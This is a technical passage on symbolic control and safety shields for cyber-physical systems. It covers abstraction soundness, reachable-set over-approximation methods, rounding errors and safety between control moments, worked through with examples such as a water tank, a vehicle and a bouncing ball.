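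Any two safety controllers can be combined into another by allowing every action that at least one of them allows. Each allowed action leads back into the domain of the controller that allowed it, where another allowed action exists. Combining all safety controllers this way gives the most permissive one. This doesn't work for tasks that require reaching a goal. If one controller steers a robot around a pillar to the left and another steers it to the right, an agent that alternates between them may stay in front of the pillar forever.

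The agent's choice among the allowed actions can greatly affect performance. In *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers*, Meyer, Rungger and colleagues (2017) computed most permissive safety controllers for a building's heating and ventilation system and for a cart-pole, then chose among the allowed actions to reduce a cost. They varied how heavily the choice weighed future costs. The best weighting and those proposed in earlier work gave costs that differed by a factor of up to 50, though safety was guaranteed in every case. They also showed that if several cells contain the current state, the controller may use any of them. The induction above gives the same result, because every cell containing the current state is winning.

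### Necessity and the canonical case

The two conditions of a feedback refinement relation are also necessary. Reissig and colleagues prove that R must be a feedback refinement relation if every controller for the abstraction can be connected to the concrete system through the lookup alone, and the resulting cells and actions could always have occurred on the abstraction too. The core of the argument is that if a state in cell C can reach cell C′ under action a, but the abstraction lacks this transition, then a controller that takes a in C can make the concrete system step from C to C′, which never happens on the abstraction.

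The theorem covers all controllers, so one missing transition doesn't make every shield unsafe. In the small tank, filling in the cell [4, 5) can lead to [4, 5), [5, 6) or [6, 7). If a modeller forgets [5, 6), the relation fails, but the shield stays the same because [5, 6) is a winning cell. The omission would matter under another safety rule, such as one that forbids levels between 5 and 6. An abstraction that satisfies all the conditions can serve for any safety rule, as long as the modeller labels the cells correctly.

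Abstract states can be grid points or arbitrary symbols instead of cells, but Reissig and colleagues show that this generality gains little. Given any abstraction with a feedback refinement relation, one can replace each abstract state with the set of concrete states it stands for. These sets form a cover: together they contain every concrete state, though they may overlap. The new abstraction is related to the concrete system by set membership, and to the old abstraction by another feedback refinement relation. So any control problem that can be solved with the old abstraction can also be solved with one made of cells.

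The result requires that two abstract states standing for the same set of concrete states be interchangeable in the abstraction's transitions. This holds automatically if no two abstract states stand for the same set. The argument also uses the fact that feedback refinement relations can be chained. If a fine grid soundly abstracts the system and a coarse model soundly abstracts the grid, then the coarse model soundly abstracts the system.

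### Approximate bisimulation

Another approach uses grid points instead of cells as the abstraction's states. A point q may be related to a state x only if the two are at most ε apart. The relation is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε if every move in either model also has a matching move in the other that leads to another related pair. A simulation requires matching in only one direction. Approximate bisimulation also has an alternating version, which keeps the two players' moves separate.

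For example, suppose the next state is ρx + a, where ρ is a fixed positive number and a is the action. The grid points are η apart, and the abstraction computes ρq + a and rounds it to the nearest grid point, which adds an error of at most η/2. If x and q start at most ε apart, their successors are at most ρε + η/2 apart. This is no more than ε exactly when

η ≤ 2(1 − ρ)ε

With ε = 0.1, the grid spacing can be 0.1 if ρ is 0.5, but only 0.02 if ρ is 0.9. If ρ is 1 or more, no spacing satisfies the inequality, because rounding errors can add up faster than the system shrinks them.

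The usual assumption is therefore incremental stability, which means that two copies of the system that receive the same actions converge, wherever they start. Calbert and colleagues use a weaker property, incremental stabilizability, which allows a feedback controller to help bring the copies together. Many systems that need a shield lack incremental stability. For example, two cars that start a metre apart and receive the same commands stay a metre apart, and two poles balanced at slightly different angles fall away from each other. A feedback refinement relation does not require incremental stability, though in an unstable system the successors of a cell spread out and the abstraction becomes less precise.

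Because x and q can differ by up to ε, the abstract game has to use a smaller safe set than S. This set, S₋ε, consists of the points whose entire ε-neighbourhood lies in S. If S is [2, 8] and ε is 0.1, then S₋ε is [2.1, 7.9]. A controller that keeps q in S₋ε therefore also keeps x in S.

Matching in the other direction limits how conservative this margin can make the abstraction, which an ordinary one-way relation does not do. Suppose some controller can keep the concrete system inside the set S₋₂ε, which has a margin of 2ε. The matching abstract states are at most ε away, so they stay inside S₋ε, and a controller can win the abstract game too. So if no controller can win the abstract game, no controller with the same actions can keep the concrete system inside S₋₂ε.

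Reissig and colleagues note that their two counterexamples are also approximate bisimulations with ε = 1, so both defects remain. To see the effect on a shield, suppose that ρ = 0.5, η = ε = 0.1, q = 0, x = 0.1 and the action is 0.14. The abstraction moves to 0.14, which rounds to 0.1. The system moves to 0.19, which is still within ε of 0.1 but closer to the grid point 0.2. If 0.1 is winning and 0.2 is losing, a shield that looks up the nearest grid point finds no allowed action. The shield therefore has to remember q and update it after every action.

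Safety margins are also useful with ordinary cells. *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems* (Sundarsingh, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes the safe set by a function B that is zero or positive exactly on the safe states. The paper counts a cell as safe when B at its centre is at least Lη/2, where L is the most B can change per unit of distance and η is the widest side of a cell. For the small tank, B can be the distance to the nearer limit, so L is 1 and the test accepts all six cells from [2, 3) to [7, 8). If the modeller can only show that L is at most 2, the test accepts only the middle four.

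### Measurement error

The induction assumes that the shield finds a cell that contains the current state. When the state is near a grid line, a small sensor error can lead the shield to the neighbouring cell instead. Reissig and colleagues conclude that a controller built on non-overlapping cells and an exact lookup can't be robust to measurement error, however small. The problem appears only on a physical machine, because in a simulator the program knows the exact state.

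To account for sensor error, the modeller lets each cell represent every true state in which the sensor could report that cell. If the error is at most e, this enlarges the cell by e on every side. The modeller then checks the availability and successor conditions for the enlarged cells, which overlap. The same induction works, with "every cell containing the state" replaced by "every cell the sensor could report".

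Suppose the small tank's sensor can be off by 0.2. When the reading is in [4, 5), the true level is at least 3.8 and below 5.2. Filling brings the level to between 4.5 and 6.5, so the next reading falls between 4.3 and 6.7, in the same three cells as before. But [2, 3) and [7, 8) now count as unsafe, because a reading of 2.1 may come from a level of 1.9, and a reading of 7.9 from a level of 8.1. Solving the game again gives a shield that leaves the agent no choice in the four remaining safe cells. It must fill in [3, 4) and [4, 5) and drain in [5, 6) and [6, 7).

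Moving the grid lines up by 0.2 recovers part of the loss. The lowest cell is then [2.2, 3.2), and every reading in it comes from a safe level. Five cells are now safe, and the agent can choose freely when the reading is between 4.2 and 5.2.

Reissig and colleagues show that treating measurement error as one more disturbance in the system's motion can produce a controller that fails on the real system. In their example, states b and c can't be distinguished from the sensor's readings, and the task is to reach state d. The faulty model adds the error to the transitions, so a move to c may end in b or c. It also lets the controller choose its action based on the true state, so taking action 1 in b and action 0 in c solves the task on this model. On the real system, the state may be c while the sensor keeps reporting b. The controller then takes action 1 every time, and the system stays in c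 forever. Enlarging the cells prevents this mistake, because the chosen action then has to work for every state that could have produced the reading.

Errors in carrying out an action, by contrast, belong in the transitions. If a command to open a valve halfway may open it anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, the successor set has to include the results of every opening in that range.

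## Bounding where a cell can lead in one control period

For the small tank, finding a cell's successors takes only a few additions. Most machines need a differential equation, which gives the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u) + d(t), with |dᵢ(t)| ≤ wᵢ

Here u is the agent's action, and the disturbance d may vary within the bounds w during the control period τ. For each cell and action, the modeller computes a set containing every state the system can be in after time τ. Every cell that this set touches becomes a successor. Any such over-approximation is sound, so the choice of method affects only the computing time and the number of successors that the system cannot actually reach.

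Even modest examples can need thousands or millions of these computations, as Coogan notes in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, so most methods accept a larger set to get a faster answer. The set covers only the states reachable at the end of the period. The states passed through on the way form a "reachable tube", which *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) defines separately.

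### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of numbers, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. The result always contains the true range, but it can be too wide because the method treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, which is called the dependency problem. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], then x − x comes out as [−1, 1] instead of 0.

To see its effect on a differential equation, take dx/dt = −x, with x starting in [1, 2] and τ = 0.1. The first step is to find an a priori enclosure, a range that x cannot leave during the period. Suppose we guess [0.8, 2]. In that range x falls at a rate of at most 2, so it drops by at most 0.2 in the period and stays above 0.8, which confirms the guess. The second step is a Taylor expansion:

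x(0.1) = x − 0.1x + 0.005x(s)

Here x(s) is the state at some unknown moment of the period, so it lies in the enclosure. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 2] − [0.1, 0.2] + [0.004, 0.01] = [0.804, 1.91], while the true range is about [0.905, 1.810]. The computed range is wider than the starting range [1, 2], although the system pulls its states together. Writing 0.9x instead of x − 0.1x removes the repeated variable and gives [0.904, 1.81], which is almost exact.

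More terms and smaller boxes also help. *Robustly Complete Synthesis of Memoryless Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Reach-and-Stay Specifications* (2018) proves that the computed winning set approaches the true one from inside when the order is high enough and the intervals are small enough. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes a similar result by Reissig and Rungger for reaching a target in minimum time. The computed times are never below the true times and converge to them as the abstraction's errors shrink to zero.

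Boxes also cause a wrapping error because their sides stay parallel to the axes. A frictionless oscillator with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ rotates its states around the origin. After a quarter turn, the square with half-width 1 centered there lands exactly on itself. But if a program computes the turn in two steps and encloses each result in an upright box, the half-width grows to √2 and then to 2. With ten steps it reaches about 3.8, and as the steps shrink it approaches e^(π/2), or about 4.8. A grid adds more wrapping error at the end of every period, because the game replaces the final set with whole cells.

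### Growth bounds

Reissig and colleagues follow only the centre of each cell and bound how far the other states can stray from it. Let c be the centre, r the vector of half-widths, and φ(τ, c, u) the point that the centre reaches without disturbance. Every possible end state then lies in the box φ(τ, c, u) ± r′, where

r′ = exp(Lτ) r + ∫₀^τ exp(Ls) w ds

The first term is the spread that was already present in the cell, after the dynamics have stretched or shrunk it. The second is the spread that the disturbance adds during the period. L is a matrix that bounds the partial derivatives of f:

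Lᵢⱼ ≥ ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ if i = j, and Lᵢⱼ ≥ |∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ| otherwise

These inequalities must hold throughout a convex a priori enclosure. Comparing two trajectories explains the two cases. If a coordinate's own dynamics pull it towards a fixed value, the gap between the trajectories in that coordinate shrinks, so the diagonal entries can be negative. The gap in another coordinate may have either sign, so the off-diagonal entries must allow for the worse one.

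For dx/dt = −x, L is −1. The centre of [1, 2] moves from 1.5 to 1.357 and the half-width shrinks from 0.5 to 0.452, which gives the exact range. If L used the absolute value of its diagonal entry, the half-width would grow to 0.553.

The formula also applies to the small tank. Suppose its level changes at the rate u + d, with d between −0.3 and 0.3 and τ = 1. The rate doesn't depend on the level, so L = 0 and r′ = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Filling moves the centre of [4, 5) to 5.5, which gives a range from 4.7 to 6.3, as in the earlier table.

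The method requires f to have continuous derivatives, and the modeller must know enough about f to bound them. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that growth bounds therefore depend on a model of the system. But the method needs little computation. If all cells have the same size and one L holds for the whole grid, r′ depends only on the action, so a program computes it once per action. Each cell then needs only one simulated trajectory, from its centre.

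Rungger and Zamani (2016), in *SCOTS*, present a tool that works this way. For each cell and action, it does the following:

1. It adds the sensor error to r and finds r′ by solving dr/dt = Lr + w.
2. It simulates the centre for time τ.
3. It builds the box around the end point, adding the sensor error again, and lists every cell the box touches.
4. If one of these cells lies outside the grid, it makes the action unavailable. Otherwise, the listed cells become the successors.

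Grid-based over-approximations are still common. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) computes shields from them, and *CSymPlan* (2026) uses one with a feedback refinement relation to plan robot arm movements.

### A vehicle and an aircraft

The vehicle in the maze of Reissig and colleagues has a position (x₁, x₂) and a heading x₃. The inputs are its speed and steering angle. With a speed of 0.9 and the wheels straight, the equations are

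dx₁/dt = 0.9 cos x₃, dx₂/dt = 0.9 sin x₃, dx₃/dt = 0

Only the heading affects these rates, and the derivatives with respect to it are never larger than 0.9 in size. So L has two non-zero entries, L₁₃ = L₂₃ = 0.9. Its square is zero, which reduces exp(Lτ) to 1 + Lτ, where 1 is the identity matrix. The cell's half-widths are 0.1, 0.1 and π/35, and τ is 0.3. The half-width of each position coordinate therefore becomes

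0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 × π/35 ≈ 0.124

The half-width of the heading doesn't change.

Suppose the cell's centre is at (5, 5) and the vehicle faces along the first axis. The centre moves to (5.27, 5), and the box runs from 5.146 to 5.394 along the first axis and from 4.876 to 5.124 along the second. The cells are 0.2 wide, with edges at 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3, so the box touches two columns and three rows. The heading range still fills its old cell exactly, but it also touches the neighbour on each side because the cells are closed, which gives three heading cells. If we ignore obstacles, the cell has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 successors.

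The bound is almost exact sideways but loose in the direction of travel, where the true positions run only from 5.169 to 5.370. Here the looseness adds no columns to the successors, because the true range touches the same two. Simulating only the corners of a cell is unsafe, because the vehicle gets furthest when it points straight ahead, in the middle of the heading range. The corners reach only 5.369, so a cell beginning just beyond that point would be missing from the successors.

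The matrix L depends on the input. At a speed of 0.9 with the sharpest steering, the two entries are about 1.06. A single matrix for all inputs would have to use this value even for a stationary vehicle, whose position half-width would then grow from 0.1 to 0.129 instead of staying the same. With input-dependent bounds, Reissig and colleagues obtained the 37,266,181 transitions mentioned earlier and solved the game. With input-independent bounds, they obtained 43,288,873, only 16 per cent more, but the game had no solution. However, the vehicle had to patrol between two regions forever while avoiding obstacles, which is harder than safety alone, so a shield might still have been possible with the looser bound.

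Computing the vehicle's transitions took 2.25 seconds. An earlier method took 13,509 seconds for a similar problem with a much simpler task, although on an older processor.

The second example is a DC-9 aircraft coming in to land, with its speed, flight path angle and altitude as the state. The thrust may differ from the command by 5,000 newtons and the angle of attack by 0.25 degrees. Reissig and colleagues multiplied these errors by bounds on their effect to get w. For example, w allows the speed's rate of change to differ from the planned rate by up to 0.108 metres per second squared. Computing the model's 9.38 billion transitions took 674 seconds, and solving the game took another 26 seconds.

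To get a tighter bound on where a cell can lead without refining the grid, a program can cover the cell with smaller boxes, bound where each box can lead and combine the results. This multiplies the number of simulations but adds no abstract states. To save memory, the program can recompute transitions when it needs them instead of storing them. Macoveiciuc (2024) does this in *Computational Efficiency in Symbolic Optimal Control* for safety games in which each cell's successors fill a box, so the memory required grows with the number of cells instead of the number of transitions.

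### Mixed monotonicity

A system is monotone if raising any part of the state or disturbance never lowers any part of the next state. The lowest corner of a cell then leads to the lowest possible successor and the highest corner to the highest, so two evaluations are enough to bound where the cell can lead.

Coogan and Arcak (2015), in *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems*, extend this to systems in which some effects are positive and others negative. Let F(x, d) be the next state. They use a decomposition function g(x, d, y, e) that equals F(x, d) when y = x and e = d, never decreases in x and d, and never increases in y and e. If x lies between x̲ and x̄, and d between d̲ and d̄, then

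g(x̲, d̲, x̄, d̄) ≤ F(x, d) ≤ g(x̄, d̄, x̲, d̲)

To get the lower bound, each variable that raises the result takes its lowest value and each one that lowers it takes its highest. Coogan and Arcak give an example with two state variables and two disturbances, whose first coordinate is

F₁ = 5x₁ − x₂³ + 5d₁²

Let x₁ lie in [0.6, 1], x₂ in [0.3, 1] and d₁ in [0, 0.3]. The lower bound is 5 × 0.6 − 1³ + 0 = 2, and the upper bound is 5 × 1 − 0.3³ + 5 × 0.3² = 5.423. Both values can occur, as is always the case when no partial derivative changes sign, but the box may still include combinations of coordinates that cannot occur together.

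The method needs two evaluations regardless of the number of variables. Coogan and Arcak cite another method, based on polytopes (flat-sided regions), in which the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

For differential equations, Coogan combines the lower and upper corners into one system with twice as many variables. A single simulated trajectory of this system gives both corners of the box at time τ, accounting for the worst disturbance. Under mild conditions, every system has a decomposition function, and there is a formula for the tightest one. For the vehicle, the tightest function would give the exact forward range from 5.169 to 5.370. But the formula contains a minimisation and a maximisation that may have no simple solution, and even a simple solution can involve a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Tight Decomposition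 Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) therefore suggests that a looser function may sometimes be preferable. One can often build a looser function from bounds on the derivatives. Each off-diagonal derivative needs a bound on only one side, whereas a growth bound needs both.

The result is still an upright box, and for the oscillator's quarter turn it has the same half-width of 4.8 as the box from a growth bound. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) reduces this kind of error by computing several enclosures, for example in different coordinates, and intersecting them.

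Fully monotone systems allow a much larger saving. If a lower value of one variable is always at least as safe, the winning region can be stored as one threshold for each combination of the other variables' values. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) computes these thresholds on a graphics processor. With N cells in each of d dimensions, it stores on the order of Nᵈ⁻¹ integers. For a grid of 210³ cells, that is about 44,000 integers instead of 9.3 million, though memory still limits the resolution.

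### Zonotopes and Taylor models

Other methods use shapes that can tilt. A zonotope consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the gᵢ are fixed vectors. A linear map turns one zonotope into another exactly, so the oscillator's square simply rotates and its area never grows. Zonotopes also avoid the dependency problem for linear calculations, because two quantities that depend on the same αᵢ keep that connection and x − x gives 0. For nonlinear systems, the program approximates the dynamics by a linear map and adds a bound on the error. A Taylor model goes further and describes the end state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval for the remainder.

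These more accurate descriptions grow as the computation proceeds, unless the program simplifies them and accepts a larger set. The program must then find the cells that the final shape touches. Replacing the shape with its bounding box is fast but brings back some of the error. For example, a square turned by 45 degrees has a bounding box with twice its area.

| Method | What the modeller must supply | Main work per cell and action | Main source of impossible successors |
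|---|---|---|---|
| Interval Taylor expansion | formulas for f and its derivatives | interval evaluations at each time step | repeated variables and upright boxes |
| Growth bound | bounds on the derivatives of f | one trajectory from the centre | worst-case derivatives |
| Mixed monotonicity | a decomposition function | one trajectory with twice as many variables | upright boxes and loose decompositions |
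| Zonotopes and Taylor models | formulas for f and bounds on the approximation error | set operations at each time step | approximation errors and conversion to cells |

### Jumps within the period

Derivative bounds assume the state changes smoothly, but the velocity of Brorholt and colleagues' bouncing ball jumps when the ball bounces or is hit. Gravity accelerates the ball at −9.81 metres per second squared. When the ball hits the floor, its velocity reverses and is multiplied by a random factor between 0.85 and 0.97. The agent decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball, and a hit has an effect only at a height of 4 metres or more. A hit sends a rising ball downwards. If the ball is falling at less than 4 metres per second, a hit raises its speed to 4 metres per second.

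Suppose the ball is 0.3 metres up and falling at 6 metres per second. It hits the floor 0.048 seconds later at 6.47 metres per second and rebounds at 5.50 to 6.28, depending on the damping. When the period ends, it is 0.27 to 0.31 metres up and rising at 5.0 to 5.8 metres per second. With cells 0.02 wide, this one starting state can already lead to about 40 cells.

A cell can also contain some states from which the ball bounces during the period and others from which it does not. One example is the cell covering heights from 0.6 to 0.7 metres, again with the ball falling at 6 metres per second. A ball that starts above about 0.65 metres is still falling when the period ends, at 7 metres per second. A ball that starts lower has bounced and is rising at 5.8 to 6.8 metres per second. The end states lie within about 5 centimetres of the floor. If a program encloses them in a single box, the box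 also contains a ball at rest on the floor, which the shield must prevent. Since a hit has no effect at this height, the cell would count as losing whatever the agent does. The program should instead split the set at the bounce and keep the two parts separate.

Brorholt and colleagues also computed sound transitions with JuliaReach, a tool for set-based reachability. It divided each period into 100 steps of 0.001 seconds, and the whole shield took 41 hours to compute, so they prefer sampling.

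Exact transitions are decidable for the ball, but trigonometric functions can make them undecidable. For the ball, we ask whether a starting state, a bounce time of at most 0.1 seconds and a damping factor exist that together lead to the target cell. This question involves only polynomials, and Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement of this kind about real numbers. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with an unrestricted sine can express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution.

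This rules out an exact method that works for every system, though exact methods may still be easy to find for particular systems. Over-approximation avoids the problem because the program can add any transition it cannot exclude.

### Rounding errors

The formulas above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double precision, 0.7 + 0.1 gives 0.7999999999999999. If this is the upper end of a successor range, the program omits the cell that starts at 0.8, and the abstraction is no longer sound. The order of operations also affects the result. *Synthesizing invariants by solving solvable loops* (2016) gives the example of adding 2⁶⁴, −2⁶⁴ and 2⁻⁶⁴, which yields 2⁻⁶⁴ if the two large numbers cancel first and 0 otherwise.

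Solving the differential equation numerically adds another error. In their case studies, Rungger and Zamani use an ordinary Runge–Kutta method, which follows a trajectory in small steps without bounding the error. For the vehicle, it takes five steps of 0.06 seconds. The errors are probably tiny compared with cells 0.2 wide, but the proof of soundness doesn't cover them. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which uses the tool Dionysos, explicitly makes its guarantee conditional on the abstraction being sound.

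The gap is larger when a proof uses a rough approximation of the differential equation. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its shields with a pendulum model that uses Euler's method, which computes the next state as the current state plus τ times its rate of change. For dx/dt = x with x = 1 and τ = 0.1, Euler's method gives 1.1, while the true value is about 1.105. An upper limit of 1.103 would hold in the approximation but not in the original system. A guarantee for the Euler model applies to the original system only if the modeller also bounds this difference.

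A rigorous implementation rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and it adds a bound for every approximation it makes. Macoveiciuc describes a program called ABS that does this for growth bounds. It uses libraries for high-precision and interval arithmetic, and it has separate bounds for several errors:

- the error from replacing the trajectory of the centre with a Taylor polynomial, and the rounding error in evaluating that polynomial
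- the same two errors for the growth bound
- the rounding errors from adding half-widths together and from adding them to the centre.

ABS can also check for numeric overflow and invalid array positions while it runs, but these checks slow it considerably. Its error bounds are too conservative for some examples, so the program contains a function that sets them to zero, but using it removes the numerical guarantee.

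Zonotopes are another way to track rounding. *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) uses one group of αᵢ for the exact calculation and another for the rounding errors. It also covers cases in which rounding makes a program take the wrong branch, which could happen when a simulation checks whether the ball has reached the floor. However, methods of this general kind can greatly overestimate rounding errors and have difficulty modelling errors that cancel out, according to *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025).

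Rounding also affects the shield at run time. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) distinguishes errors within a computation from the error of storing a physical state with limited precision. The cells are already enlarged to allow for sensor error, and the modeller can treat the storage error as part of it.

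## Safety between the moments of control

The safety proof given earlier covers only the states in which the agent makes a decision. A shield can therefore be correct and still let the system cross an unsafe region between two decisions.

Suppose a car travels at a steady 30 metres per second with a control period of 0.2 seconds, so it covers 6 metres per period. A railway track lies between 102 and 106 metres, and the car must stay off it. With cells 1 metre wide, a car in the cell [100, 101) will be in [106, 107) at the next decision. Both cells are safe, so the shield can let the car drive on, even though it will spend 0.13 seconds on the track.

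Researchers know about this gap but often don't address it. Brorholt and colleagues, in their work on state-space transformations, say they are interested only in safety at discrete points in time. In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018), Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues call this common practice and add that it implicitly assumes periods and grid sizes for which no "holes" occur between consecutive cells. They repeat the caveat in a footnote in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018). In both papers, they mention that assumptions about the system's growth rate could make this condition precise, but leave that outside their scope.

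Even without holes, the system can leave the safe set between decisions. A vehicle that moves from one cell to its diagonal neighbour usually passes through a third cell, which may be unsafe. A system can also leave the safe set and return to the cell it started in. Suppose a ball must stay below 5 metres, and at one decision it is at 4.99 metres and rising at 0.5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later it is at 4.991 metres, in the same 2-centimetre height cell, but in between it rose to 5.003 metres.

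The gap is harmless for safety rules whose violations always last at least one control period, because every such violation includes a decision time and the game rules it out. The bouncing ball from the earlier sections is an example, because a ball that has come to rest stays at rest.

Designing the controller in continuous time doesn't necessarily keep the system safe between the moments of control. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014) point out in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* that the usual continuous-time analysis lets the controller change its input at any moment, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to a controller that has to hold each input for a whole period.

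### Shrinking the safe set

One remedy is to keep the system far enough from danger at each decision that it cannot reach danger and return before the next one. Let M be the state's maximum speed, including the effect of disturbances. As before, S₋ᵣ is the set of points whose entire r-neighbourhood lies in S. Kaynama and colleagues prove that if r = Mτ and the state of a linear system is in S₋ᵣ at every decision, it also stays in S between decisions.

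The speed bound is enough to prove that the state stays in S between the moments of control. At any time s before the end of the period, the state has moved at most Ms, which is less than Mτ. It started at least Mτ away from everything outside S, so it is still in S.

Half this margin, r = Mτ/2, is enough if the state is checked at both ends of the period. At time s, the state is at most Ms from where it started and at most M(τ − s) from where it will end. The smaller of these distances is never more than Mτ/2, so if both end points lie in S₋ᵣ, the whole path lies in S (taking S to include its boundary). The safety game checks both end points because the end of one period is the start of the next. The lemma of Kaynama and colleagues also requires every decision state to lie in the smaller set, so its margin is twice as large as necessary.

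For the car, the full margin adds 6 metres on each side of the track, which lengthens the forbidden zone from 4 metres to 16. The half margin adds 3 metres on each side, for a total of 10. With the half margin, even a thin wire across the road becomes a zone 6 metres long, and a car that moves 6 metres per period can't cross it without being inside it at some moment of control.

If only the speed bound is known, no smaller margin works, because a disturbance could push the state outwards for half the period and back for the other half. However, the modeller can use a separate bound for each variable. For a speed limit, the relevant bound is on the car's acceleration. If the car accelerates at no more than 5 metres per second squared, the half margin is 0.5 metres per second.

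Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap (2026), in *Scalable and Approximation-Free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use a similar margin for robots whose exact equations are unknown. They compute a controller for an imaginary point whose velocity is the control input, and a second controller keeps the real robot within a distance λ of that point. If ū is the largest input, h the control period and η the cell width, they shrink the safe set by

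λ + ūh/2 + η

The middle term is the half margin, since ū is the point's top speed. The last term compensates for how cells near obstacles are classified. A cell counts as an obstacle only if it lies wholly inside the enlarged obstacle, so a cell that partly overlaps it counts as free. A state in such a cell can be up to η too close to the obstacle. A modeller who marks every overlapping cell as unsafe doesn't need this term.

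In the pendulum example, the angle must stay within 0.2 radians of upright, λ is 0.018 and ū is 0.1 radians per second. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the half margin would be only 0.005 radians. The modeller could reduce λ to 0.01, but the imaginary point could then move only about a tenth as fast, because the real pendulum must stay closer to it.

### Checking the whole path

A speed bound ignores direction, so it also counts paths that the system can't follow. A more precise remedy is to compute a reachable tube T(C, a), a set that contains every state the system can visit during one control period if it starts in cell C and the agent takes action a. The modeller then makes action a unavailable in C unless T(C, a) ⊆ S, and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. Removing actions preserves the feedback refinement relation, because its availability condition only forbids the abstraction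 from offering actions that the concrete system lacks.

When the car is in the cell [100, 101), the tube is [100, 107), which overlaps the track, so driving on is ruled out. The iteration then works backwards to the last cells from which the car can still brake in time.

The tube must avoid unsafe states, but it may pass through losing cells as long as the path ends in a winning one. A cell is losing if the agent has no safe choice when it makes a decision there, and the agent makes no decisions along the way.

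To compute a tube, a program can divide the period into short pieces and bound the state throughout each piece with the methods of the previous section. Bounds at the dividing moments alone would miss the motion between them. If the program divides the car's 0.2 seconds into 20 pieces, the car still moves 0.3 metres within each piece. Widening the set at each dividing moment by 0.15 metres covers the positions in between, by the same argument as for the half margin. The a priori enclosure from interval arithmetic is already a tube, though often a wide one.

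Tubes also work for systems with jumps. A ball's velocity jumps at a bounce, so no finite M bounds its rate of change, and the margins above don't apply to a rule about velocity. A program can still split a tube at the bounce, just as it splits a successor set.

### Margins built into the abstraction

Jun Liu and Necmiye Ozay include margins in the definition of the finite model. The version in *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* represents each cell by a grid point q and uses three margins. A grid point counts as safe only if every state within δ of it is safe. Before computing successors, the modeller enlarges the starting cell by Γ₁(q). The modeller also enlarges each possible target cell by Γ₂(q′) and adds a transition if the reachable set touches the enlarged target.

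The guarantee holds in continuous time if every state the system visits from the enlarged starting cell stays within δ of q. Since q is safe only if its whole δ-neighbourhood is safe, the system can't reach an unsafe state before the next decision. The theorem also covers other tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. The margins Γ₁ and Γ₂ account for delays and sensor errors.

The same δ applies to every cell, so it has to be large enough for the worst one. It must be at least half a cell's width plus the furthest the system can move in one period. Using the end point as well could halve the second part, but the argument doesn't do this. Das and colleagues object that margins of this kind grow in proportion to the system's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how strongly its motion depends on its state. That can make them very conservative.

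The small tank shows the drawbacks these methods can have. Its level changes by at most 1.3 per second, so M = 1.3. With τ = 1 second and cells of width 1, δ must be at least 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8. The table again labels each cell by its lower edge.

| Method | Cells counted as safe | Winning cells | Cells with a free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision times only | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 | 4, 5 |
| Margin Mτ = 1.3 | 4, 5 | none | none |
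| Margin Mτ/2 = 0.65 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | none |
| Margin Mτ/2 + η = 1.65 | 4, 5 | none | none |
| Grid-point margin δ = 1.8 | 4, 5 | none | none |
| Reachable tube | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 | 4, 5 |

Filling always raises the level and draining always lowers it, so the level between two decisions stays between its values at those decisions. The original shield was therefore already safe between decisions, and the tube removes nothing from it. The margins don't account for this, and three of the four leave no shield.

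Coarse cells increase the loss. With very fine cells, the full margin would remove about 43 per cent of the tank's safe range and the half margin about 22 per cent. Both losses are proportional to the control period. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proves that, if the dynamics are locally Lipschitz continuous, abstractions exist from which a controller can be found despite such losses, whenever the task can be achieved with some robustness to spare. These abstractions may need very small cells and short control periods.

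A margin needs one speed bound and almost no computation, whereas a tube must be computed for every pair of cell and action. A program that already follows each trajectory in small steps can save the intermediate sets, so the extra work is often modest. The tube is the better choice where the half margin excludes too many safe states.

### Choosing the control period

A shorter control period reduces the margin and lets the agent correct mistakes sooner. With τ = 0.1 instead of 1, filling the small tank adds between 0.07 and 0.13 per period, so each cell leads only to itself and one neighbour. With tubes, the agent can choose freely on [3, 7) instead of [4, 6). With τ = 2, a shield exists but leaves the agent no free choice anywhere. With τ = 3, no action is safe in the two middle cells and every other cell can lead to one of them, so no shield exists on this grid.

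Long periods also give disturbances more time to act and, in an unstable system, let the states of a cell spread further apart.

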